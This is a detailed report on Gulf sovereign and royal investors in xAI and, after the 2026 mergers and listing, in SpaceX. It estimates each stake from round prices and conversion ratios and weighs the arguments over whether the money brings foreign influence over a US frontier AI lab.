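# Gulf sovereign investors in xAI and foreign influence over a US frontier AI lab

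## xAI, its Gulf shareholders and the question of foreign influence

xAI is the American company behind Grok, a family of large AI models that answer questions, write code and generate images. Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded it in 2023. Between 2024 and 2026 state-controlled investors from Qatar, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia put money into it, as did a Saudi prince's investment company. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026 and sold its own shares to the public in June. The Gulf investors therefore now own stock in a listed defence contractor that also trains frontier models, meaning models at or near the leading edge of what AI can do. Their stakes are small as a share of the company. Whether they nonetheless give foreign governments some say over it, or some view into it, is a matter of dispute.

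### How an AI start-up became part of a defence contractor

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. In March 2025 it absorbed X, the social network that Musk had bought in 2022 when it was still called Twitter, and eleven months later SpaceX absorbed them both. In its prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company accounts for the two mergers as deals "between entities under common control". In plain words, Musk stood on both sides of each.

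This history matters for the ownership question because shares moved with the companies. An investor who had kept a stake in Twitter came to hold xAI shares and then SpaceX shares without setting out to invest in AI or rockets. SpaceX began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, after selling shares at $135 each, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026).

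Concern about the owners comes partly from what the AI business builds. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that its computing capacity grew from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 in mid-2026. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, its largest model at that point. X is another source of concern. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok in March 2026, and Grok draws on some 350 million posts and interactions a day. Most posts are public, but the operator of a social network also holds unpublished user data, such as phone numbers and login records.

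The government is also a customer. xAI sells Grok to public agencies under the name xAI Gov. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national-security launches of 2025, and it runs Starshield, a satellite network built for US government and national-security users. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) put US government business at roughly a fifth of the company's revenue. A fund that bought into xAI in 2024, when it was buying a stake in an AI developer, now owns part of the Pentagon's main launch provider.

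xAI wanted so much outside money because the AI business, including X, took in $3.2 billion in 2025 but spent $12.7 billion on capital equipment, mostly for data centres. Few investors can invest on that scale, and several of those who can are in the Gulf.

### Who the investors are

Most of xAI's Gulf shareholders are sovereign wealth funds, or companies that such funds have set up or backed. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns and runs for its own purposes, usually to turn oil and gas income into wealth that will last after that income ends.

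The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is a government body founded in 2005. *QIA 2025* (Qatar Investment Authority, 2025), the fund's self-assessment against a voluntary code for sovereign funds, says that it answers to a Supreme Council chaired by the Amir, Qatar's ruler, who also appoints its board and chief executive. In March 2026 the Amir named a new board under Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saud Al Thani (The Peninsula, *Amir reconstitutes Board of Directors of Qatar Investment Authority*, 2026), who was already governor of the central bank (Zawya, *Amir issues decision appointing Board of Directors of Qatar Central Bank*, 2025). The board also includes the finance and energy ministers (Doha News, *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board*, 2026).

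QIA says it invests "on purely economic and financial basis without political considerations", and a separate board committee oversees its American investments. That may well be how its staff pick deals, but the people who run the state could change the policy. The xAI stake is also part of a pledge to invest $500 billion in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) took the purchases as a sign that Doha keeps its economic priorities separate from regional tensions, but a pledge of that size can just as easily be seen as diplomacy.

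Sultan Haitham bin Tariq created the Oman Investment Authority (OIA), Oman's sovereign wealth fund, by decree in 2020. Melissa Hancock's survey of Gulf investors for Fortune, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026), lists OIA with QIA and Kingdom Holding among the backers of xAI's December 2024 fundraising.

**The United Arab Emirates.** Two Abu Dhabi institutions, the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, founded the technology investor MGX in 2024. Its chairman at the launch was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. When xAI announced its last private fundraising in January 2026, it named MGX and QIA among the investors but did not disclose how much each had invested, according to a news report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Mubadala was also one of SpaceX's largest outside backers before the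 merger, according to Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk’s ventures*, and Hancock notes that two more Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, invested in SpaceX in 2022.

**Saudi Arabia.** Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the prime minister, chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. PIF held about 154 million SpaceX shares at the end of June 2026, according to CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026). Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026) reported that by the end of September the position was worth $23.25 billion and made up about 80 per cent of the fund's reportable US stocks. PIF owns only a little over 1 per cent of SpaceX, though.

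HUMAIN is a Saudi AI company launched in 2025 with PIF's backing and chaired by the crown prince. It invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger and called itself a "significant minority shareholder", as quoted in Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain invests $3bn into Musk’s xAI*. After the merger, its stake was about 0.24 per cent of the combined company, according to Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*. Adding this stake to PIF's own holding could count the same shares twice, since a fund's US filings can include shares that its subsidiaries own.

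Kingdom Holding differs from the sovereign investors in xAI because it is a listed company owned mainly by its chairman, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the Saudi royal family. Accounts of "Gulf sovereign money" in xAI often blur this difference. Alwaleed owns 78.1 per cent of the company, PIF owns 16.9 per cent and other shareholders own the remaining 5 per cent, according to Kingdom Holding Company's *Integrated Annual Report 2025*. The company first invested in Twitter in 2011 and later put money into xAI directly. At the end of June 2026 it held 42.4 million SpaceX shares worth about $7.25 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Release*. That stake is 0.34 per cent of SpaceX.

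Kingdom Holding is not a sovereign fund, but the prince does have ties to the Saudi state. The Saudi authorities detained him in a crackdown in 2017, and he struggled afterwards to recover his political and financial standing, according to TRENDS MENA's *Al-Waleed to sell 16.87 percent of his firm to Saudi sovereign fund*. PIF acquired its stake in Kingdom Holding in 2022, when it bought 625 million shares from him. In April 2026, Kingdom Holding agreed to buy 70 per cent of the football club Al Hilal from PIF. Shareholder registers don't show how freely the prince could refuse a request from the crown prince.

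### Rounds, valuations and votes

Most of these investors bought in while xAI was private. A private company raises money in funding rounds (Series A, Series B and so on), selling new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares is the company's valuation, which determines how much of the company a given sum buys. HUMAIN's $3 billion would buy a controlling stake in many firms, but it equals only about 0.24% of the merged company's $1.25 trillion value.

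Investors in a funding round usually get preferred stock, which carries contractual privileges that common stock lacks. The standard privilege is repayment before common shareholders if the company fails or is sold cheaply. Investors may also negotiate a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, or information rights, which give them access to company data that common shareholders do not see. Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company goes public, and most of the privileges then lapse. However, side agreements can remain in force after the conversion, and companies rarely publish them in full.

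SpaceX also has two classes of shares, so a shareholder's voting power can differ from their ownership stake. Class A shares, which are sold to the public, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, and SpaceX calculated that he would have about 82.4 per cent of all votes after the listing. All other shareholders, including the Gulf investors, would share the remaining 17.6 per cent or so.

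Advocates of shareholder rights dislike this share structure. Just before the listing, the US Council of Institutional Investors wrote to SpaceX about it and cited the council's long-standing principle of one share, one vote (CII, 2026). Yet the structure also limits the influence of foreign states, because it reduces the voting power of PIF and QIA in the same way as that of American pension funds.

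### The American safeguards

Two sets of US rules apply here. The first governs reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies under the Treasury secretary that reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. It can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or refer it to the president, who can block it or order a sale. CFIUS has long reviewed foreign takeovers, and since a 2018 law it can also review some minority stakes in a "TID US business", a company that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Whether it can review such a stake depends largely on whether the stake is a passive investment, which brings only money and ordinary votes, or a covered investment, which comes with access, board or decision rights. CFIUS works confidentially, so it may have reviewed an investor without any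 public announcement.

The second concerns foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), the Defense Department's test for companies that hold security clearances. Unlike CFIUS, which reviews transactions, the FOCI test assesses whether a foreign interest could affect a contractor's handling of classified work.

### What "influence" can mean

Arguments about the Gulf stakes often go wrong because people use "influence" to mean several things. Someone thinking of voting power will find talk of foreign influence absurd because Musk holds 82.4 per cent of the votes, but that figure will seem irrelevant to someone thinking of data centres.

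Influence can mean formal rights such as votes, board seats and vetoes. These are the easiest to check, at least where they appear in a company's charter. On votes alone, the Gulf investors cannot pass or block anything against Musk's wishes. It is harder to establish whether any of them negotiated further rights in a private contract.

Foreign influence can also mean access to information. An investor with no hope of winning a vote might still learn what a company is training, where its security is weak, or what it plans to buy. For a foreign state, this could be worth more than a board seat. Listing reduces this advantage somewhat, since a public company has to publish its finances, but those disclosures do not cover model designs or user records, which is where privileged access would matter.

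Influence can also mean informal leverage, which comes from having something the company wants. Besides buying shares, HUMAIN announced in November 2025 that it would build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI and that Saudi Arabia would roll out Grok, as Circuit reported. Such a relationship can matter without a clause in a share agreement or a threat, because managers who hope to get money, electricity or customers from a government have a reason to keep it happy. Musk's control shuts shareholders out of formal decisions, but it also means that anyone seeking a favour has only one person to persuade. These are inferences about incentives and do not show that any Gulf investor has asked for anything.

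Views of the Gulf money differ widely. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, whom Hancock quotes, sees the Gulf's appetite for AI spending as "an external accelerator" for the United States. Circuit suggested that supplying Musk with large pools of long-term capital may increase Middle Eastern investors' influence in future. Both claims could be true. There is sharper disagreement about whether the investors got any rights beyond those of an ordinary shareholder, and whether such rights survived the conversion into SpaceX stock. It is also disputed whether CFIUS or the Defense Department's rules can reach stakes of around 1 per cent or less in a company that one American controls, and whether funds whose boards answer to a ruler behave like other investors once they own the shares or sometimes act for the state. Another open question is whether rules written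 about share ownership apply at all if the real leverage lies in data centres and future funding.

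## How the stakes were bought and converted, 2022 to 2026

No public register lists SpaceX's Gulf shareholders. In its prospectus, the company had to name only its directors, its top executives and anyone with more than 5 per cent of a class of voting stock, and none of those named is a Gulf investor. Information about who bought what comes from Saudi stock-exchange filings, a US securities filing, company announcements and press reports, some of which rely on a single unnamed source. Kingdom Holding has disclosed its share count, but QIA has not, so estimates of QIA's stake are mostly guesswork.

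SpaceX published the price of every series of xAI stock and the ratios at which shares in one company converted into shares in the next. So if an investor has disclosed how much it paid and in which round, readers can estimate its current holding.

### Twitter shares and Qatari cash

The oldest stake began as an investment in Twitter. According to Kingdom Holding's account in MEED, the company and Prince Alwaleed invested $130 million in 2011. Kingdom Holding has told the Saudi exchange that it has held its stake since 2015. The 2011 date may refer to the prince's first purchase and the 2015 date to the company's.

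When Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, he offered shareholders $54.20 a share in cash. The prince and his company instead swapped their Twitter shares for shares in Musk's new parent company. They exchanged almost 35 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI*. The swap made the prince the second-largest investor in the new company but brought no new Saudi money into the deal.

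Qatar did bring new money. Musk's May 2022 financing disclosures listed a $375 million commitment from Qatar Holding, a QIA subsidiary. It was made months before the takeover closed, so it is good evidence of what Qatar intended to pay but slightly weaker evidence of what it paid. The foreign money in the deal prompted calls in Washington for a national-security review.

### Buying into xAI, 2024

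xAI sold its Series B shares from May 2024 at $11.97 each. The company announced a $6 billion round, but SpaceX later counted 584.9 million Series B shares, which comes to $7.0 billion, so xAI probably went on selling after the announcement. Kingdom Holding bought $400 million worth.

Series C followed in December and raised $6.0 billion at $21.65 a share. Kingdom Holding invested another 1.5 billion riyals ($400 million) and told the Saudi exchange that it had paid from its own resources, according to Argaam's *KHC acquires stake in xAI for SAR 1.5B* (2024). QIA and OIA also invested, as did MGX, which xAI named in its list of Series C investors that month. None of these three state-backed investors published an amount.

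Some press accounts get Kingdom Holding's entry into xAI wrong. Hancock, for instance, describes Kingdom as a foundational investor in the Series C, but according to its own exchange filing, it had already invested the same amount, $400 million, in the Series B seven months earlier. The share price nearly doubled between the two rounds, so $400 million would have bought about 33.4 million shares in the spring but only 18.5 million in December.

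After the second purchase, a post on X described Alwaleed as the second-largest shareholder in both X and xAI. That may well have been true, but Musk held so much of both companies that the second-largest stake could be much smaller than his.

### The X merger and the round of September 2025

On 28 March 2025 xAI absorbed X. Each X share became 2.776 xAI shares, in a deal that valued the merged business at $113 billion, according to MEED. Alwaleed and QIA had already chosen to invest in xAI, and the merger increased their holdings.

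xAI next sold a Series D at $36.56 a share. SpaceX itself bought about 55 million of the 175 million shares, for roughly $2 billion, well before it bought the whole company. Its prospectus does not identify the other buyers, so a Gulf purchase in this round is possible but undocumented.

In September, Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that xAI had raised more than $10 billion in another round at a $200 billion valuation, with money from QIA and Kingdom Holding. Bloomberg attributed this to one unnamed source. A second unnamed source said xAI also wanted to borrow $3.5 billion for data centres.

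This was probably not a separate round. SpaceX's list of xAI stock goes straight from Series D at $36.56 to Series E at $75.46, and xAI had sold $13.5 billion of Series E by the end of December 2025. Bloomberg's source was most likely describing commitments to Series E made before xAI had settled the final price. If so, adding the September money to the $20 billion that xAI announced in January counts much of it twice.

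In January, xAI named QIA as a Series E investor, which supports the September report of the fund's involvement. Kingdom Holding's reported involvement lacks similar support, because xAI left the company off the list and the share counts below suggest that its holding leaves little room for a large third purchase.

### Series E and the date of HUMAIN's purchase

xAI announced on 6 January 2026 that it had completed Series E and raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. Besides QIA and MGX, the announcement, which DBL's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* reproduces, names the chipmaker Nvidia, the asset manager Fidelity and several others. xAI did not say how much of the total was debt, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out.

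SpaceX's accounts suggest that the headline figure was equity alone, with no debt included. xAI had authorised 265 million Series E shares, which at $75.46 each come to almost exactly $20 billion. The accounts also show that the round was less finished than "completed" implies, since xAI had sold only about two-thirds of those shares a week before the announcement.

HUMAIN was not on the January list, but it later said that its $3 billion was part of Series E. The deal closed just before SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, so it most probably closed in January. Hancock dates the investment to February, which is when HUMAIN announced it, but a February purchase would have had to happen more or less on Sunday 1 February.

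### Following $3 billion through the SpaceX merger

At the merger, each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and the Series B, C, D and E preferred stock all converted into ordinary Class A shares. Any repayment priority the Gulf investors had bought with their xAI shares therefore ended in February, four months before the listing.

On 4 May SpaceX split its stock five for one, giving every holder five shares for each old one without changing the size of anyone's stake. The split has confused some comparisons, because earlier share counts need to be multiplied by five and earlier prices divided by five.

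With those ratios, HUMAIN's $3 billion works out as follows:

- $3 billion ÷ $75.46 = 39.76 million xAI Series E shares
- 39.76 million × 0.1433 = 5.70 million SpaceX shares
- 5.70 million × 5 = 28.5 million SpaceX shares after the split
- 28.5 million ÷ 12.54 billion shares outstanding on 1 May 2026 = 0.23 per cent

This assumes that HUMAIN paid the standard Series E price and that the whole sum went into shares. HUMAIN has not published a share count to compare it with. Tesla's holding offers a check on the method, because Tesla also got its SpaceX shares through xAI, and SpaceX disclosed that Tesla holds 18,990,195 of them. Working backwards from that number at the Series E price gives $2.000 billion, which is unlikely to be so round by accident.

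This result differs slightly from the commonly cited Bloomberg estimate of 0.24 per cent because the two use different share counts. SpaceX's count on 1 May included 1.3 billion restricted shares granted to Musk since January, and the listing then added more shares. HUMAIN owns about 0.21 per cent of the 13.58 billion shares outstanding in November 2026.

HUMAIN made no gain on the day of the merger, because it swapped $3 billion of xAI stock from the Series E round for $3 billion of SpaceX stock. The deal priced SpaceX shares at about $527, according to a person whom Reuters quoted in KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. That matches the xAI share price of $75.46 divided by the exchange ratio of 0.1433, which is $526.59. xAI's price per share did not change, even though the merger valued the company at $250 billion and its last reported valuation was $230 billion. The $20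 billion difference, which looks like a premium in press coverage, is probably just the cash raised in Series E.

HUMAIN's gain came with the listing, when its shares were worth about $3.8 billion at the offer price of $135. This is consistent with EnterpriseAM's estimate of up to $4 billion.

### Why the sums paid are a poor guide to the stakes

Early money bought far more of SpaceX than late money did. The table applies the same conversion to $100 million invested in each round.

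| xAI round | Price per xAI share | SpaceX shares after the split | Value at the $135 listing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, from May 2024 | $11.97 | 5.99 million | $808 million |
| Series C, December 2024 | $21.65 | 3.31 million | $447 million |
| Series D, 2025 | $36.56 | 1.96 million | $265 million |
| Series E, to January 2026 | $75.46 | 0.95 million | $128 million |

Kingdom Holding's two purchases cost $800 million and should have produced about 37.2 million SpaceX shares. HUMAIN paid almost four times as much but holds fewer shares. News stories that rank the Gulf investors by cheque size therefore put them in the wrong order, and an unpublished investment by QIA or OIA in 2024 could have produced more shares than a larger one in 2026.

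If 37.2 million of Kingdom Holding's 42.4 million SpaceX shares came from its xAI purchases, only about 5 million are left to account for its old Twitter stake and anything it bought later. The prince personally owns another 0.29 per cent of SpaceX, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding says SpaceX stake could be worth nearly $6bn after IPO* (2026). That is roughly 36 million shares.

Most of the 2022 rollover probably belongs to Alwaleed himself, and most of Kingdom Holding's stake probably comes from money it deliberately put into AI. This inference is based on prices and share counts, and it would not hold if Kingdom Holding had sold or transferred shares along the way. If it is right, PIF, as a minority owner of Kingdom Holding, has little financial interest in the Twitter portion.

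The Saudi rollover of $1.9 billion seems to have become around 42 million SpaceX shares. If Qatar's $375 million investment from 2022 converted on the same terms, it became about 8 million shares, or 0.06 per cent of the company.

Kingdom Holding's published valuations are consistent with its share count. It valued the stake at $4.47 billion at the end of March 2026, or $105.40 per share held, one-fifth of the $527 merger price. Much of that was a paper gain from the merger. In February, the company told the Saudi exchange that the new xAI valuation would add 11.6 billion riyals (about $3.1 billion) to its net assets, according to Argaam's *KHC says xAI revaluation increases NAV by SAR 11.6B* (2026).

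MEED reported that Kingdom Holding, in a post on X in February, put its own and the prince's investments in Musk's companies at $9.2 billion. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kingdom Holding’s Share Jumps 10% After Revealing Billions Stake in SpaceX* reported that Kingdom Holding's exchange disclosure before the listing gave it and the prince a combined 0.63 per cent of SpaceX, worth about $8.3 billion at the same SpaceX valuation. The exchange disclosure is more trustworthy because a listed company answers to a regulator for what it files.

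Kingdom Holding's 0.34 per cent matches SpaceX's share count before the listing. SpaceX has issued many shares since, so the same 42.4 million shares now make up about 0.31 per cent.

### PIF's 154 million shares

PIF has the largest disclosed Gulf stake in SpaceX, but how it acquired those shares is less clear than for any of the smaller Saudi holdings.

The evidence for the size of PIF's stake is good, because large investment managers must report their US-listed shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter on Form 13F. *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that PIF's filing of 16 November 2026 listed 154,146,835 Class A shares at the end of September. That is about 1.1 per cent of the company. PIF had reported the same number for the end of June.

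A 13F doesn't list purchase dates or prices, and as Ehsan notes, nobody has confirmed how PIF got the shares. The best clues are two press reports. In April 2026, Reuters' sources said PIF already owned just under 1 per cent of SpaceX and was discussing an order of about $5 billion in the coming listing (Gad, 2026). In June, Bloomberg's sources said PIF had ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, according to Eye of Riyadh's *PIF bids for shares in SpaceX’s IPO* (2026).

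These figures are consistent at the top of the range. Just under 1 per cent of SpaceX before the listing was fewer than 125 million shares. To reach 154 million, PIF needed at least 29 million more, which would have cost $3.9 billion at the listing price. A $5 billion order, filled in full, would have bought 37 million. So if the sources were right about the earlier stake, PIF probably bought $4 billion to $5 billion of stock in the listing or very soon after it.

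Gad's report described part of the order as protection against dilution, the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares. According to EnterpriseAM, it was unclear how much of the order served that purpose and how much was new money. Nearly all of it appears to have been new money. SpaceX offered 555.6 million new shares, and an owner of 1 per cent could keep its percentage by buying 1 per cent of them, for about $750 million.

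EnterpriseAM also wrote that PIF had held its SpaceX exposure "through two separate doors", HUMAIN and Kingdom Holding. HUMAIN's 0.24 per cent plus PIF's 17 per cent share of Kingdom Holding's 0.34 per cent comes to only about 0.3 per cent, which can't explain the stake that Reuters' sources described. Either PIF already owned a good deal of SpaceX directly, or the sources were wrong.

Under US filing rules, the 154 million may include HUMAIN's 28.5 million, but PIF's recent practice suggests that it doesn't. PIF used to report a large holding in the video-game publisher Take-Two. It then transferred the shares to its wholly owned subsidiary Savvy Games Group, and the position disappeared from PIF's next 13F. Arab News reported the change in *Saudi Public Investment Fund cuts US equity holdings to $12.9bn*. PIF acknowledged in a separate filing that regulators could still treat it as sharing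 control of the Take-Two stock.

If PIF treats HUMAIN as it treated Savvy, HUMAIN's shares come on top of the 154 million. That is the better guess, but it rests on one precedent involving a different subsidiary, and the 13F totals alone are not enough to confirm it.

PIF, HUMAIN, Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed together own about 1.7 per cent of SpaceX if PIF's figure already includes HUMAIN's shares, and about 1.9 per cent if it does not. For comparison, Founders Fund, an American venture firm led by Peter Thiel, owns roughly 3 per cent, according to Fortune (2026).

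### Gulf orders in the listing

Besides PIF, the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, according to the same Bloomberg sources. They expected QIA to make a significant commitment too. Kuwait has not appeared earlier in this account, and its reported order was for stock in a company about to list, on the same terms as other buyers.

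In a popular listing, banks usually give investors fewer shares than they order, and SpaceX has not published how many shares each investor received. PIF's allocation can be estimated from its later filing, but this report has no comparable evidence for Kuwait or Qatar.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street’s Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) says the prospectus and other disclosures revealed Gulf investors to be "the backbone" of the $75 billion fundraising. That seems too strong. If PIF, Kuwait and QIA had each ordered $5 billion and received all the shares they ordered, they would have supplied a fifth of the money, which is a lot for three funds but well short of a majority.

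### What each investor holds, as far as anyone can tell

The percentages below all use the 13.58 billion shares outstanding in November 2026, so some are lower than the figures the investors themselves quote.

| Investor | Entry | Known amount | What it became | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom Holding | Twitter, 2011 or 2015; xAI Series B, 2024 | $400 million in Series B and $400 million in Series C, plus part of the Twitter rollover | 42.4 million shares, 0.31% | Saudi exchange filings |
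| Prince Alwaleed, personally | Twitter, 2011 | Part of the $1.9 billion rollover | About 36 million shares, 0.27% | Exchange filing for the percentage; share count inferred |
| QIA | Twitter takeover, 2022; xAI Series C and E | $375 million committed in 2022; xAI amounts unpublished | Unknown | Participation documented, size not |
| OIA | xAI Series C, 2024 | Unpublished | Unknown | Participation documented, size not |
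| MGX | xAI Series C and E | Unpublished | Unknown | Participation documented, size not |
| HUMAIN | xAI Series E, by January 2026 | $3 billion | About 28.5 million shares, 0.21% | Own statement; share count inferred |
| PIF | Before the listing, according to unnamed sources | Order of $1–5 billion reported | 154.1 million shares, 1.1% | US filing for the size; origin unconfirmed |

QIA, OIA and MGX are the three xAI investors whose stakes have no published size. The 5 per cent disclosure rule puts a loose upper limit on each stake, because SpaceX would have had to name any of them that owned more than about 347 million Class A shares in May 2026.

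The size of the rounds sets a tighter upper limit on what QIA, OIA and MGX hold. xAI's entire Series C became about 199 million SpaceX shares, or 1.5 per cent of the company today, and its entire Series E became at most 190 million, or 1.4 per cent. The three funds shared those rounds with Fidelity, Nvidia, HUMAIN, Tesla, Kingdom Holding and many American venture firms. Unless they also invested in rounds where they have not been named, or bought a lot of stock in the listing, their combined holding from xAI is very likely below 2 per cent and could easily be below 1 per cent.

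These ceilings cover only stakes acquired through xAI. Direct SpaceX stakes held by Mubadala and the other Abu Dhabi companies would be additional, and their size cannot be inferred from the xAI rounds.

All of these investors can now reduce their holdings with little notice. Kingdom Holding agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, which ends in the second week of December 2026, with earlier releases tied to SpaceX's results and share price. SpaceX's general terms placed no such restriction on shares bought in the listing itself. PIF's filing for the end of December, due in mid-February 2027, will show whether it kept its 154 million shares.

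## The case for welcoming Gulf money and the case for fearing it

Most of the public argument about Gulf money in American AI is not about xAI. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has mainly defended selling AI chips to the Gulf, while Senate Democrats have mainly attacked the UAE's dealings with the Trump family. The head of Anthropic, a rival lab, has given an unusually frank account of what Gulf shareholders might do to an AI company. All of these arguments bear on xAI, but often only with a further inference, and some of those inferences are weaker than the original arguments.

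### Why Washington and the funds want the money in

The case for welcoming the money has five premises:

1. Frontier AI costs more than American investors alone will supply.
2. The Gulf stakes are small and passive, so the money comes without control.
3. The Gulf states are security partners that keep their agreements.
4. If the United States refuses them, they will take their money and their business to China.
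5. Investment ties their economies to American technology.

If all five hold, the United States loses more by turning the money away than by taking it.

"We want them to be the piggy bank for US AI," Sacks said of the Gulf states in 2025, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He added that the chip deals require Gulf buyers to make matching investments in the United States.

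xAI needed outside capital, having spent about four times its 2025 revenue on capital equipment. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one private round in May 2026. MGX's first fund alone closed with $49 billion in commitments (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*), and the UAE has announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The capital argument is weaker for SpaceX today than it was when xAI was selling its Series B shares, because the labs have begun to list. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a concurrent private placement, according to Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026). Gulf funds were among the buyers, but the two listings show that public markets can now supply sums that only a handful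 of private investors could offer in 2024.

The claim that the stakes are harmless rests on their small size and Musk's voting power. It also fits official policy, since the White House (2025) welcomed passive investment from all foreign persons in its America First Investment Policy. However, the passive stakes described there have "no voting, board, or other governance rights", while SpaceX's Class A shares carry votes.

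The funds describe their aims much as any investor would. QIA disclaims political considerations, and an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had helped it keep an attractive average price, as Varghese reports. The spokesperson put MGX's unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion. Returns like that could explain the purchases on their own, but they don't rule out other aims.

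Sacks has personally vouched for the Gulf governments on security. "I know that our Gulf state partners will honour our security agreement," he said in July 2025 (The National, 2025). By March 2026 Iran was bombing data centres in the UAE, and Sacks cited the attacks as evidence against the "bogus" claim that the UAE would divert its American chips to China. If the data centres were serving China, he said, "I don't think they would be getting bombed right now by Iran" (The National, 2026).

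The bombing is good evidence of which side Iran thinks the UAE is on, but much weaker evidence about leaks, because a firm in a country that Iran attacks can still have Chinese customers, suppliers or staff.

Sacks argues that rejecting the Gulf states would "drive them into the arms of China" and create "a Huawei Belt and Road". Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips, and the Belt and Road is Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The argument is serious for chips, since a country that can't buy from Nvidia may well buy from Huawei. It is less clear that the argument applies to shares. A fund that xAI turned away could invest in Chinese AI, but it could also buy shares in OpenAI or build in Europe, as MGX is doing in France with the AI company Mistral.

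Gulf funds' acquisitions and investments in China rose from about $100 million in 2022 to $2.3 billion in 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Mideast wealth funds draw greater U.S. scrutiny over China ties* (2023). In the same year they took part in US deals worth more than $23 billion, though that total isn't directly comparable because it includes other investors' money. The available figures are old, but China looks like a growing sideline for these funds and not yet a place that could absorb all the money the US refused.

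On tying the Gulf to American technology, Sacks said at Davos in January 2026 that market share decides who wins the AI race. If the world is using American chips and models in five years, he said, "that suggests the US won" (The National, 2026). In xAI's case, the closest match is HUMAIN, which bought shares and also announced that Saudi Arabia would roll out Grok.

Investment alone does not create this tie, though. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the UAE's government services platform relies on Tencent Cloud and that Huawei Cloud is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. It recommends that Washington use the AI deals to demand changes, such as replacing Chinese cloud providers with American ones. Gulf money might therefore bring Gulf governments into closer alignment with the US if Washington attaches conditions, but a fund that buys xAI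 stock without them has promised nothing about which cloud providers its government uses.

Musk has shown his view mostly through his actions. He took Qatari money for Twitter, his companies sold shares to Gulf investors in at least three xAI rounds, and he went with Trump to the Middle East in May 2025.

### Why others want to keep it at a distance

The opposing case does not need to claim that a 1 per cent shareholder can outvote Musk. Its premises are these:

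1. Shareholders get access to a company's managers, and sometimes to its information, that outsiders don't.
2. A company that expects to need more money avoids offending the people who have it.
3. State funds answer to rulers, who may want things other than profit.
4. The UAE has ties to Chinese firms through which American technology could leak.
5. The officials who should catch any of this may have a financial interest in the investors.

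If these hold, a stake can be small and passive on paper and still be a risk.

The oldest worry is about access. *The national security grounds for investigating Musk's Twitter acquisition*, a Brookings paper written just after the takeover closed in October 2022, examines the outside investors who had pledged $7.1 billion towards it. Investors linked to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar accounted for about 42 per cent of that sum, but their contribution was only about 7 per cent of the $44 billion price, and most of it was Prince Alwaleed's existing shares rather than new money.

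Brookings worried less about the investors' voting power than about Twitter's data and political influence. Twitter stored personal information on tens of millions of Americans and was a central place for political argument, so foreign influence over it was a risk to elections. Saudi agents had already worked inside the company. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called for a CFIUS investigation within days of the closing. The Brookings researchers thought President Biden had strong grounds to block the deal, or at least to make the foreign investors of concern sell. X now belongs to SpaceX, so that argument applies to the same shareholders as much today as it did in 2022.

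The argument about SpaceX has so far centred on China. In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that Chinese investors might obtain non-public information about the company, including "details on its contracts or supply chain" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A Gulf investor could obtain information the same way, but the senators did not say that any were doing so. Their warning would apply to QIA or PIF only if the fund receives such information and its government would use it against American interests or pass it on.

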